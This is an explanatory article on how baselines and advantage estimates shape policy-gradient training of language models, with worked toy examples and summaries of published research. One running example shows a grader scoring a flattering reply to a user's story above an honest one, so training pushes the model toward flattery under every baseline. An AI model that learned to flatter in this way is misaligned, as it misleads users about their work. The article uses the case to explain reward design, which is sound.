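# Advantage baselines in policy-gradient training as implicit counterfactual comparisons

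## How policy-gradient training decides what to reinforce

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour rather than from worked examples. Developers of language models use them for tasks where a person or a program can grade an answer but nobody has written down the ideal one. Most of these algorithms subtract a number, called the baseline, from the score and train on the difference. That difference is a comparison between what the model did and something it might have done instead, and the choice of baseline determines the alternative.

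The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over actions given a context. For a language model, the context is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and an action can be a single token (a word or piece of a word) or a complete response. The reward is the score, and the return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode. When a model answers one question and receives one grade at the end, the return equals the reward.

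### The update

Training repeats a short loop. The policy draws an action at random according to its current probabilities, a grader scores the result, and the algorithm shifts the model's parameters by

Δθ = α · w · ∇ log π(a | x)

Here θ is the parameters, α is a small positive learning rate, and π(a | x) is the probability of action a in context x. The term ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the sampled action fastest. The grader affects the update only through the weight w. A positive weight makes the sampled action more likely, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a weight of zero leaves the model unchanged.

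Only the sampled action receives a direct signal. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) points out that the probabilities of the other actions change only because all the probabilities must sum to one. Raising the probability of the sampled action therefore lowers the combined probability of the actions that weren't sampled.

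The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single end-of-episode weight multiplies every token's term equally, whether the token belongs to a decisive step or to filler. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an algorithm of this kind, with one reward at the end of several time steps. He reported that it was especially slow, which he found unsurprising because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all the earlier steps. When rewards arrive along the way, practitioners usually weight each action by the return from that step onward, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

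### Why raw reward makes a poor weight

If w is simply the reward, which is the obvious choice, a response that earns 5 gets the same upward push whether the model usually earns 2 or 8 on that prompt, even though 5 is a good result in the first case and a poor one in the second.

A toy case shows how training on raw rewards reinforces a worse answer every time the model picks it. A model has two possible answers to a prompt: A, which always earns 5, and B, which always earns 4. One parameter θ controls the choice through the logistic function, so that A has probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p when the model picks A and −p when it picks B. With p = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, picking A changes θ by 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = +0.25, which makes A more likely. Picking B changes θ by 0.1 × 4 × (−0.5) = −0.20, which makes B more likely.

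On average, θ still rises by 0.025 per step, so the method is right in expectation. But each step is eight to ten times that average, and half of the steps go the wrong way. Each B also makes the next one more likely, so an early run of Bs tends to continue. Williams described learning in a single unit with two possible outputs and always-positive rewards as a biased random walk, with a nonzero probability of settling permanently on the inferior output.

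Subtracting 4.5 from each reward gives A a weight of +0.5 and B a weight of −0.5, so drawing either one moves θ toward A.

| Baseline | Change in θ after A | Change in θ after B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.250 | −0.200 | +0.025 |
| 4.5 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| 100 | −4.750 | +4.800 | +0.025 |

As Williams observed, any baseline between the two rewards moves the model toward the better answer at every step. The baseline of 100 would be a very bad choice for training because it strongly penalizes every answer the model gives. The proof below shows why its average update is still the same as the others.

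### V, Q and the advantage

The value 4.5 was no accident. It is the model's average reward on that prompt, and the general version of it has a standard name. Write G for the return from the current point onward and E for an average over everything that the policy and its surroundings might do from there. Then:

V(x) = E[G | x], the value function: the expected return from context x if the policy simply carries on.

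The action-value function, Q(x, a) = E[G | x, a], is the expected return if the policy takes action a now and carries on as usual afterwards.

The advantage function, A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behavior in state x.

V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices, V(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) Q(x, a), so the advantages in any context sum to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Unless all its actions are equally good, some have positive advantage and others negative.

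An action's advantage therefore also changes as the policy changes, even when its reward does not. As a good answer becomes more likely, training reinforces each sample of it less and discourages each sample of a worse answer more. In the toy case with p = 0.5, answer A has an advantage of +0.5 and B of −0.5. Once training has raised p to 0.9, V is 4.9. A's reward is still 5, but its advantage is now only +0.1, while B's is −0.9.

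The exact Q is unknown during training, so the algorithm subtracts V, or more often an estimate of V, from one sampled return G. For a given context and action, G − V(x) averages to A(x, a), but a single sample can be far from A(x, a) if the environment or the rest of the episode is noisy. Practitioners also call this sampled difference the advantage, and they use the word for a return minus any baseline, even one that doesn't resemble V.

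### Why the baseline drops out of the average

Suppose the baseline b(x) depends on the context but not on the sampled action. Its contribution to the average update, leaving aside the learning rate and the minus sign, is

E[b(x) ∇ log π(a | x)] = b(x) Σₐ π(a | x) ∇ log π(a | x)

= b(x) Σₐ ∇π(a | x)

= b(x) ∇ Σₐ π(a | x) = b(x) ∇ 1 = 0.

The middle step uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π / π, which cancels the probability in front. The probabilities sum to one for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Williams proved the result this way, and it implies his main theorem, that with a constant learning rate shared by all parameters, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward for every permissible baseline.

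"Permissible" covers two conditions, and each supports a particular line of the proof.

The baseline's average contribution is guaranteed to be zero only if the samples come from the current policy, because the sum weights each action by the same π that appears inside the logarithm. For example, if the training data come from an older copy of the toy model that chose A 80% of the time, while the current model chooses it 50% of the time, the average change in θ depends on the baseline. It is +0.16 with no baseline, +0.07 with a baseline of 3, and −0.02 with a baseline of 6, which makes the worse answer more likely. The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one, so that the baseline's average contribution is zero again.

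The baseline must also not depend on the sampled action, because otherwise b cannot be factored out of the sum. The algorithm then increases the average of reward minus baseline instead of the average reward. If the toy model's baseline is 5 when it says A and 3 when it says B, A gets a weight of 0 and B a weight of +1, so the model learns to say B. Milder forms of this error are easy to introduce by accident. For example, a running average of rewards breaks the condition if it already includes the reward being judged. Williams explicitly ruled this out by requiring that the baseline be computed without the current output or the current reward. Mesnard and colleagues state more generally that the baseline may be any function of the context at the moment of acting, but that variables influenced by the action generally bias the update.

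Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline is independent of the sampled response, given the prompt. The baseline can be random, come from another trained model, or differ between prompts. It can even be badly wrong, like the 100 in the table. But the proof covers only the average, and a real training run has finitely many steps, so the choice of baseline can still matter a good deal.

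### Two meanings of "instead"

Calling an advantage a comparison with what might have happened is still ambiguous, because the comparison could be with the average outcome or with the likely outcome under the conditions at the time. For example, a woman who usually drives through town takes the ring road one Tuesday and reaches work in 50 minutes. The route through town takes 35 minutes on average at that hour, so the ring road was 15 minutes slower than average for her usual route. But a burst water main had closed a bridge in the centre that morning, and colleagues who drove through town needed 70 minutes, so the ring road was 20 minutes faster than the town route that day.

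The 35-minute figure comes from an interventional comparison, which sets the result against the average result of another action, with fresh luck. The 70-minute figure comes from a same-luck comparison, which keeps the burst main in place and changes only the route. Both are correct, but here they have opposite signs, so updating on one would teach a learner the opposite lesson from updating on the other. If her choice of route has no effect on the water mains, the two comparisons agree when averaged over many mornings, because the average of the same-luck differences equals the difference between the averages.

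Q and V are interventional quantities. In a footnote, Mesnard and colleagues class one-step action values under "What would happen if" and reserve "counterfactual" for "What would have happened if". An ordinary baseline therefore gives a typical result for the same context rather than reconstructing the actual episode. Any bad luck in that episode stays in the return and enters the advantage as though the action had caused it. A driver who learns from G − V will become less inclined to take the ring road after an unlucky day, even if it was the best route that day, and she relies on other days to correct the error.

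Any baseline implies some alternative course of events, and three questions pin down which one.

Using V as the baseline compares an action with a fresh sample from the policy, rather than with one particular substitute, the best available action, or a default such as doing nothing. The fresh sample may well be the same action again. If a policy always gives the same answer and the reward for it does not vary, its advantage is always zero, which gives it nothing to learn from, however poor the answer is.

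The value of an alternative first move depends on which policy plays out the rest of the episode. V is the expected return when the current policy does so, with all its present faults. A different baseline might use an older policy or an ideal one, and in a team the other members' behaviour has to be specified too. If the action is a whole response to a single question, nothing follows it, so no policy is needed for later steps. If the action is one token, some policy still has to generate the rest of the response, and a token that opens a clever line of argument has little value if that policy cannot finish it.

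Baselines differ in which chance events they hold fixed. All sensible baselines hold the context fixed by comparing results on the same prompt or a similar one. V holds nothing else fixed, while the same-luck comparison also holds fixed every chance event that the action did not cause. Many comparisons between these extremes are possible.

### Where the comparison came from

The idea of comparing a reward with an expected reward predates the term "policy gradient". Williams traced it to Sutton's 1984 doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. In this method, called "reinforcement comparison", the learner keeps a running estimate of upcoming reward based on past experience and subtracts it from each new reward. According to Williams, Sutton tested a range of algorithms on single-unit networks with two possible outputs, and the version with reinforcement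 comparison outperformed all the others.

In 1992, Williams defined a general class of algorithms by the form of their update. It includes Sutton's scheme and the raw-reward rule, which has a baseline of zero. He named the class REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In current vocabulary, the nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is reward minus baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Williams acknowledged that his theorem covers all permissible baselines equally and so gives no reason to prefer one. The case for an adaptive baseline rested on experiments.

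The word "advantage" has a separate origin. Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, a technical report from the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory, was working on control problems in which a system must act many times a second. The methods he was trying to improve on learned Q directly. When time steps are very short, a single wrong action followed by optimal ones barely changes the total return, so the Q values of all the actions in a state crowd together while the values of different states stay far apart. A small approximation error is then enough to hide which action is best. Baird's remedy was to store the differences between actions separately:

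A*(x, a) = [Q*(x, a) − max over b of Q*(x, b)] / Δt

The asterisk means that all later actions are optimal, and dividing by the length of the time step Δt keeps the differences from shrinking to zero as the steps get shorter. Baird reported that, in simulations of a simple control problem, his method learned slightly faster than Q-learning when time steps were long and there was no noise, and more than 100,000 times faster with noise or short steps.

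Baird's advantage differs from the one used in modern policy-gradient training. It compares each action with the best action rather than the average one, and it assumes ideal play afterward, whereas V is calculated by continuing with the current policy. The best action therefore scores exactly zero and every other action scores below zero, so no advantage is ever positive. Baird's algorithm was also not a policy-gradient method, since it learned a table of advantages and used it to find the best action.

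The policy-gradient update can also use a best-action baseline, which is the expected return from taking the best action now and following the current policy afterwards. This maximum over actions does not depend on which action the model drew, so the zero-expectation proof applies. In the toy case with p = 0.5, the baseline is 5. Drawing A leaves θ unchanged, and drawing B moves it by +0.05, which makes A more likely. The average update is again +0.025, so the model learns to say A at the same average rate.

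## Constants, running averages and greedy answers as baselines

The simplest baselines are single numbers, set for the whole training run, for each batch of prompts, or for each prompt. None requires a second trained model, and none changes the average update when the samples come from the current policy. They differ in the alternative they implicitly compare each sample with and in how they affect individual samples.

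Suppose a user asks a model for an opinion on a short story, and the model has two possible answers. The honest one earns 0.4 from the grader, and the model currently gives it with probability 0.7. The flattering one earns 0.6 and has probability 0.3. Each answer has a logit, an adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. When the model samples the flattering answer, one unit of weight raises the flattering logit by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. When it samples the honest answer, one unit of weight lowers the flattering logit by 0.3. With baseline b and a learning rate of 1, the average change in the flattering logit is

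0.3 × 0.7 × (0.6 − b) − 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.4 − b) = 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.042

The terms in b cancel, but the individual samples are very different.

| Baseline | Weight on honest | Weight on flattering | Change in flattering logit after honest | Change in flattering logit after flattering | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | +0.60 | −0.120 | +0.420 | +0.042 |
| 0.46 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.018 | +0.098 | +0.042 |
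| 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.120 | −0.140 | +0.042 |

With a baseline of 0, training makes whichever answer the model gives more likely. With a baseline of 0.46, the policy's average reward, it makes the flattering answer more likely and the honest one less likely. With a baseline of 0.8, it makes whichever answer the model gives less likely. The grader scores flattery higher, so training favours flattery on average with all three baselines, and no choice of baseline can correct a reward that favours the wrong answer.

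### What each number stands for

A baseline of zero compares the answer with an imaginary outcome that receives zero reward. Its effect depends on where the grader's scale has its zero. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, failures contribute nothing to the update and the model learns only by repeating its successes. If a pass earns +1 and a fail −1, training makes failures less likely as strongly as it makes successes more likely. Moving the zero of the scale has the same effect as moving the baseline.

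Any other constant baseline compares each answer with a hypothetical one that earns the same reward on every prompt. With a baseline of 0.5, training reinforces even the worst answer to an easy prompt where all answers earn between 0.7 and 0.9, and discourages even the best answer to a hard prompt where they earn between 0.1 and 0.3.

A running average sets the pass mark automatically. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treat a complete response as one action and recommend the average of all rewards so far, an idea they credit to Williams:

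b = (1/S) Σₛ R(xₛ, yₛ)

Here S is the number of training steps, and xₛ and yₛ are the prompt and response at step s. The implied alternative is an earlier version of the policy answering some other prompt. This baseline still ignores differences in difficulty, and it lags behind an improving model. If the average reward climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 during training, the running average at the end is 0.4, so a typical answer gets a weight of +0.2. Giving recent rewards more weight reduces the lag but makes the baseline noisier.

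The greedy answer is the one the model produces by taking the most likely token at every step. Using its score as the baseline compares the sampled answer with the one the model would have produced without random sampling. Self-critical sequence training, a 2017 method for image captioning, uses this baseline, and ReMax applied it to language models in 2023. This baseline requires generating and grading one extra response for each prompt.

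In the example, the greedy answer is the honest one, so the baseline is 0.4. Honest samples then have a weight of zero and flattering ones a weight of +0.2, so the model learns only from samples that differ from the greedy answer. Once training has raised the flattering answer's probability above 50%, the baseline jumps to 0.6. Flattering samples then have a weight of zero and honest ones a weight of −0.2. With pass/fail rewards, the model learns only from sampled successes if the greedy answer fails, and only from sampled failures if it passes.

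A reference answer comes from a different model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Its score represents how good an answer the user would have received without the new training. Developers can grade the reference answers once and store the scores, but as the policy improves, its average score rises further above the stored scores and most of the weights become positive.

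The reference model must generate its answer without access to the sampled response. If developers instead used it to rewrite each response and subtracted the rewrite's score, that score would depend on the response and would not be a valid baseline. Training would favour responses that the reference model cannot improve, whether or not they are good.

### Subtracting a reference score or rewarding a win

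Developers sometimes describe their aim as beating an older model, which they can measure in two ways. They can subtract the score of the older model's answer from the new answer's reward, or they can use the probability that the new answer beats the older model's answer as the reward.

If r is the reward and s is the reference score, the expected value of r − s is the expected reward minus the expected reference score. The policy being trained does not affect the reference score, so maximizing improvement over the old model is the same objective as maximizing reward.

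When the reward is the probability of beating a reference answer, the comparison is part of the reward, and the reward is a nonlinear function of the score. If the reference answer in the example always has the same score, an answer that scores slightly higher gets the same reward as one that scores much higher.

| Reference score | Average change in flattering logit, score subtracted | Average change in flattering logit, win rewarded |
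|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.042 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.042 | +0.210 |
| 0.7 | +0.042 | 0 |

With a reference score of 0.3, both answers always beat the reference, and with 0.7 both always lose to it, so training favors neither. At 0.5, only the flattering answer wins, and training pushes toward flattery five times as strongly as it does when the reference score is subtracted. A smoother formula, such as a logistic function of the score difference, makes these changes more gradual, but the gap between the two answers' rewards still depends on the reference score.

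The two objectives can also rank behaviours differently. Suppose the reference always earns 0.5 on a coding task. A cautious approach always earns 0.6, while an ambitious one earns 1 half the time and 0.4 otherwise. The ambitious approach has the higher average reward, 0.7, but it wins only half its comparisons with the reference, while the cautious one wins them all. Against a stronger reference that always earns 0.9, the ambitious approach still wins half the time and the cautious one never wins, so the ranking by win rate reverses.

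When rewards are deterministic and there is only one prompt, an answer with a higher score never has a lower win probability, so the best answer remains at least tied for best. Even then, the gaps between answers change, and when a model shares parameters across many prompts, those gaps determine which prompts dominate training. If the win probability is the reward, the model's average win rate is an ordinary baseline to subtract from it.

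### The same average and the same variance, but different runs

A training run follows one sequence of samples, and each sample changes the probabilities of the next. The table below shows what happens in the example if the first five samples are all honest, with the baseline held fixed and a learning rate of 1.

| Baseline | Chance that the first five samples are all honest | Probability of the honest answer afterwards |
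|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 85% |
| 0.46 | 15% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 29% |

With a baseline of 0, the streak feeds itself, as in Williams's biased random walk. With the other two, it undermines itself.

Textbooks usually say that a baseline helps by reducing variance, which is how widely single updates scatter around their average. In the example, the variance of the change in the flattering logit is 0.21 × (0.54 − b)², which is smallest at b = 0.54, slightly above the policy's average reward. Baselines of 0.28 and 0.8 are equally far from 0.54, so they give the same variance, and they also give the same average update. But 0.28 makes both answers' weights positive and 0.8 makes both negative, so variance alone doesn't fully describe a baseline's effect.

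Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Variance Reduction*, built their experiments on this symmetry. They calculated the minimum-variance baseline b* at each step and compared training with b* + ε and b* − ε. They mostly used the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update to account for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy, it changes the sampled action's logit by

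α (r − b) / π(a)

and leaves the others alone, so sampling a rare action causes a large step.

Chung and colleagues' main test case was a bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and each pick has no later consequences. The three arms paid 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy picked the best arm about 0.6% of the time, the middle arm 12% and the worthless arm 88%. They plotted 15 runs for each baseline. With b* − ½, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs settled on the middle arm, as did some runs with b* itself. All the runs reached the best arm with b* + ½ and with the policy's average reward as the baseline, though convergence could be slow.

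A low baseline gives most sampled actions positive weights, so the policy tends to repeat what it has just done, an effect called "committal" behaviour. A high baseline gives most samples negative weights, which keeps the policy spread out for longer.

Chung and colleagues also proved that, on a bandit like this one, the minimum-variance baseline b* can lead to a worse arm with positive probability, while another baseline with higher variance reaches the best arm with probability 1. This can happen because b* can fall below 0.7, and each pick of the middle arm then makes the next one more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives the best arm a positive weight and every other arm a negative one, so the best arm gains probability whichever arm the policy picks.

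An even simpler case has two arms with rewards of 1 and 0 and a constant negative baseline. The policy then has a positive probability of picking the worse arm forever. In 100 simulated runs of 200 steps with a baseline of −1, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs converged on the worse arm at three increasing learning rates.

These failures depend partly on the natural gradient's large steps. For the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that the policy approaches the best arm in the two-armed problem, although in practice it could stay near the wrong one for a long time. They also tested a multi-step task, a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms in which the nearer goals were worth 0.3 and 0.6 and the furthest was worth 1. With b* − 1 as the baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal before time ran out. With higher baselines it earned more reward, but the drawback was that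 its policy had not fully converged on the best route.

### Why the average reward is a safe choice

The policy's average reward for a prompt is the value function at that prompt. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) explain why using it as the baseline keeps natural-gradient training from getting stuck. Without a baseline, training has a positive probability of settling on a suboptimal action. The value-function baseline ensures that training reaches the best action with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

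Lower variance cannot be the reason. The variance of the natural-gradient update depends on the sum over actions of r(a)²/π(a) without a baseline, or of (r(a) − V)²/π(a) with a baseline V. As the policy becomes nearly certain to choose one action, π(a) approaches zero for the others and both sums grow without limit.

Mei and colleagues studied what happens when a policy, by chance, samples the same inferior action a many times in a row. Without a baseline, each sample adds roughly the same amount to that action's logit, and the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks exponentially. With the value function V as the baseline, each update is weighted by r(a) − V. As the probability of a approaches 1, V approaches r(a) and the weight approaches zero. The logit then grows only about as fast as log t, where t is the number of samples, and the combined probability of the other actions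 falls no faster than 1/t.

That difference determines whether the policy can escape. If the chance of trying another action starts at 0.3 and halves after every sample, to 0.15, then 0.075 and so on, the policy has about a 51% chance of never trying one. If the chance falls as 0.3/t instead, to 0.15, then 0.1, then 0.075 and so on, the policy will eventually try another action with probability 1. When it finds a better action and that action becomes more likely, V rises above r(a), so the inferior action starts to receive negative weights.

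A policy can still take a very long time to escape a suboptimal action. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, Mei and colleagues started the policy with an 88% probability on the second-best action, which had an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the best. The policy stayed near the second-best action for about eight million steps before moving to the best one. The theory also assumes that the algorithm has access to the true average reward and, for noisy rewards, requires a learning rate that shrinks during training. In practice, a developer has to estimate both the average and a suitable learning rate.

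### When an older policy supplies the samples

Developers often train on responses from a slightly older copy of the model, either because waiting for new ones would leave hardware idle or because they use the same responses for several updates. The usual correction is the ratio of a response's current probability to its old one. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so it can vary enormously for a long response. Without the correction, the baseline affects which policy training ends with.

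Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the uncorrected update. If μ is the older policy that generated the samples, the update increases

J(π) = E_μ[(r(y) − b) log π(y)] = E_μ[r(y) log π(y)] − b E_μ[log π(y)]

The last average, E_μ[log π(y)], is the usual imitation objective, which is highest when the new policy copies the old one. Lowering b therefore adds imitation of the old policy, and raising b pushes the model away from the old policy's outputs.

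Arnal and colleagues worked out the end point for a policy with a separate logit for each answer. As long as b is below V_μ, the old policy's average reward, the probability of answer y converges to

π(y) = max(μ(y)(r(y) − b) − τ, 0) / (V_μ − b)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For example, suppose the old policy gives a weak answer worth 0.4 with probability 60%, a fair one worth 0.6 with probability 35%, and an excellent one worth 1 with probability 5%. Its average reward is 0.5.

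| Policy | Weak answer | Fair answer | Excellent answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.50 |
| End point with b = 0 | 48% | 42% | 10% | 0.54 |
| End point with b = 0.4 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0.72 |
| End point with b = 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

At b = 0.5, the baseline equals the old policy's average reward, and the new policy puts all its probability on the answer with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − b). The fair answer scores 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035, while the excellent one scores only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 because it was rare in the data. The new policy then never produces the excellent answer, so drawing fresh samples from it cannot recover that answer. With b = 0.4, fresh samples would contain the excellent answer six times as often as before.

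Arnal and colleagues proved that, for any baseline below V_μ, each round of training and resampling never lowers the average reward. Reaching the best answer after many rounds requires a baseline below a lower threshold, but a very low baseline slows progress. They saw the same pattern on a bandit with 100 arms. The policy shrank to a single arm when the baseline crossed the old policy's average of about 0.54, and 40 rounds of resampling did not reverse this.

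Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An older copy of the model, updated every 250 steps, generated eight answers per problem. The baseline was the average reward of those eight answers plus an adjustable shift. Accuracy tended to improve as the shift rose toward zero, but training collapsed at zero and above. All seven repeat runs with Llama 8B and a shift of zero collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 gave more stable training. They suggest a shift of about −0.1 and say that firm conclusions need larger experiments.

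With a shift of zero, the positive and negative weights on each prompt add up to zero, but *ASymPO* (2026) explains why training may still become unbalanced when an older policy supplies the samples. Each weight multiplies the log-probability that the current model assigns to a response. As the model moves away from the older policy, these log-probabilities can become very different for good and bad responses, so their contributions no longer cancel.

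Lowering the baseline can also make training reinforce failed answers to hard prompts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the weights for rewards of 1 and 0. If a fraction p of the answers pass and the baseline is 0.1 below p, a success has a weight of 1.1 − p and a failure has a weight of 0.1 − p. Failures therefore have positive weights when fewer than 10% of the answers pass. When every answer fails, the update only imitates the old policy, making all of the answers slightly more likely.

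Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues reached a different recommendation in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), after changing how the algorithm handles failures. The uncorrected update keeps pushing the probability of a wrong answer in the data toward zero long after the model has stopped giving it, with no limit on how far this can go. When they trained Llama 3 8B this way on grade-school mathematics, it ended up producing mostly degenerate text. A low enough baseline prevents this, but guaranteeing stability generally requires setting the baseline to the lowest reward, and then the model learns nothing from the worst answers.

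Their alternative multiplies the weight of each failure by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, capped at 1. A failure that the model has already abandoned therefore stops mattering, while successes keep their full weight. With this protection in place, Le Roux and colleagues used the baseline to adjust the balance between successes and failures. For rewards of ±1, a fraction p of successes in the data and a baseline of c, successes make up an effective share of

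p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

Accuracy peaked when this share was about 10–20%, whether successes made up 10% or 50% of the actual data. With 50% successes, a share of 15% requires a baseline of 0.7, far above the average reward of 0. Arnal and colleagues found that baselines above the average caused collapse, but their method had no cap on abandoned failures. The two results are compatible if high baselines cause collapse through those abandoned failures.

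*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proved that, for a broad class of off-policy updates, there are only two ways to keep the best policy in place once training has found it. One is to correct for the probability of the whole response. The other is to penalize departures from a reference policy and use a particular baseline. The penalty subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward for each response y, where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the penalty's strength.

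At the optimum of the penalized objective, every response has the same reward after the penalty. In the honest and flattering example, with the original 70/30 policy as the reference and β = 0.2, the best policy gives the honest answer about 46% of the time and the flattering one 54%. Both answers then have a penalized reward of 0.483, so the average is also 0.483 whatever mixture of the two the data contain. With that average as the baseline, every weight is zero and the policy does not change. This result requires that the response alone determines what happens next, as in plain text generation. It generally fails when the environment responds at random.

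Cao and colleagues also analysed a baseline slightly below this average. As before, the shift adds imitation of the policy that generated the data. They show that under certain conditions this amounts to pessimism, which means assuming the worst about responses for which the data give little evidence. With the average itself as the baseline, their performance guarantee requires data that cover every policy the model could learn. With the lowered baseline, the trained model can match any policy that the data cover well, up to an error that shrinks as the data grow. Because the shift moves the end point of training slightly away from the true optimum, in their analysis the size of the shift decreases in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts in the data.

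## Value-function baselines: the policy's average from the same point

A value function gives a new baseline at every point in a response, whereas a greedy answer or a running average gives one baseline for the whole response. Subtracting V(s), where the state s is the prompt plus the text so far, compares the step the model took with a step newly sampled from the same policy at s. In both cases the same policy finishes the response, and the comparison averages over the randomness of sampling.

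Suppose a model has written three lines of a proof, and the third contains a mistake that it recovers from only one time in ten. V before the fourth line is 0.1. If the model notices the mistake when writing the fourth line, and this raises the chance of success to 0.7, that line's advantage is +0.6, because the comparison takes the first three lines as given, however poor they were.

### The advantage as a causal effect

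Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, argue that the advantage is the causal effect of an action on the return. They start from the Neyman–Rubin model in statistics, which defines the effect of a treatment as the outcome under that treatment minus the outcome under another one. A policy usually has many possible actions, so the definition leaves open which one to compare with. Pan and colleagues borrow a proposal from Halpern and Hitchcock, who compare an event with what would normally have happened. For a policy, what normally happens is whatever it does on average in that state, so the effect of action a on a quantity X is

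E[X | s, a] − E[X | s]

If X is the return, this is Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage.

"Normal" only means typical of the current policy. If a customer-service model apologises in 95% of its replies, an apology has a small effect by this definition, even if customers react very badly when they don't get one.

The argument assumes that the state is fully observable and that no confounders (hidden factors) influence both the action and the outcome. For example, human support staff may offer refunds mainly to customers whose account history suggests they are about to leave. In a log that contains only the chats, customers who got refunds would then tend to leave more often than others, even if every refund made the customer more likely to stay. A model that samples its own replies avoids this problem, because the account history can affect its choice only through text it has read. The problem returns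 if developers estimate advantages from the staff's logs.

Pan and colleagues also point out that advantages can be more stable than Q values during training. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between "up", which earns 1, and "down", which earns 0, and neither choice affects what comes later. Q still includes all later rewards, so it changes whenever the policy changes at any later step. The advantage is 1 − π(up) for "up" and −π(up) for "down", which depends only on the policy in the current state. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, they found that advantages changed less than Q values from one policy update to the next.

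They expect advantages to be less stable in tree-like environments, where each action leads to a completely different branch. Text generation is tree-like because two responses that differ in one token never return to the same state. The advantage of an opening sentence can therefore change a great deal as the model gets better at finishing the argument that the sentence begins.

### Why near-certain actions receive little credit

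V averages over all the actions the policy might take, including the one under judgment. Write Q̄ for the average Q of the other actions, weighted by their probabilities. Then

V = π(a) Q(a) + (1 − π(a)) Q̄

and subtracting this from Q(a) gives

A(a) = (1 − π(a)) × (Q(a) − Q̄)

The second factor measures how much better the action is than the alternatives. The first factor shrinks that difference according to how often the policy already chooses the action.

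Suppose a model writes a correct minus sign 99% of the time and then has a 90% chance of solving the problem. The other 1% of the time it writes a plus sign, and its chance falls to 10%. The minus sign raises the chance of success by 80 percentage points, but its advantage is only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The plus sign has an advantage of 0.99 × (−0.8) = −0.792. Most samples therefore produce almost no update, and the occasional plus sign produces a large one. If the model instead wrote the plus sign 99% of the time, only the one sample in a hundred with the minus sign would give a strong signal.

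It may seem better to subtract Q̄ and give the minus sign its full credit of 0.8. But Q̄ leaves out the sampled action, so it changes with the action, which breaks the condition for a valid baseline. The result can be an update that makes the best action less likely:

| Action | Probability | Q | Q − V | Average logit change | Q − Q̄ | Average logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 0.5 | +0.02 | +0.018 | +0.20 | +0.035 |
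| Best | 5% | 0.6 | +0.12 | +0.006 | +0.13 | −0.002 |
| Worst | 5% | 0 | −0.48 | −0.024 | −0.51 | −0.033 |

With a learning rate of 1 and Q̄ as the baseline, the usual action gets so much credit that it gains probability at the expense of the best one. The factor 1 − π(a) prevents this. The leave-one-out baseline for groups of responses does not have this flaw, because it excludes one sample rather than one action, and another sample may contain the same action.

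### From one-step credit to the full return

With a critic, which is a trained model that estimates V, an algorithm can credit a step before the episode ends. It compares the critic's estimates before and after the step and adds any reward received in between. The result is the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. If V is exact for that discount, δₜ averages to the advantage of the action. In plain text generation, the chosen token determines the next state, so with an exact V and γ = 1, δₜ equals the advantage.

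Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine the errors from the current step onward:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, also between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on later rewards rather than on the critic. At λ = 0, only the first error remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving the full return minus V(sₜ).

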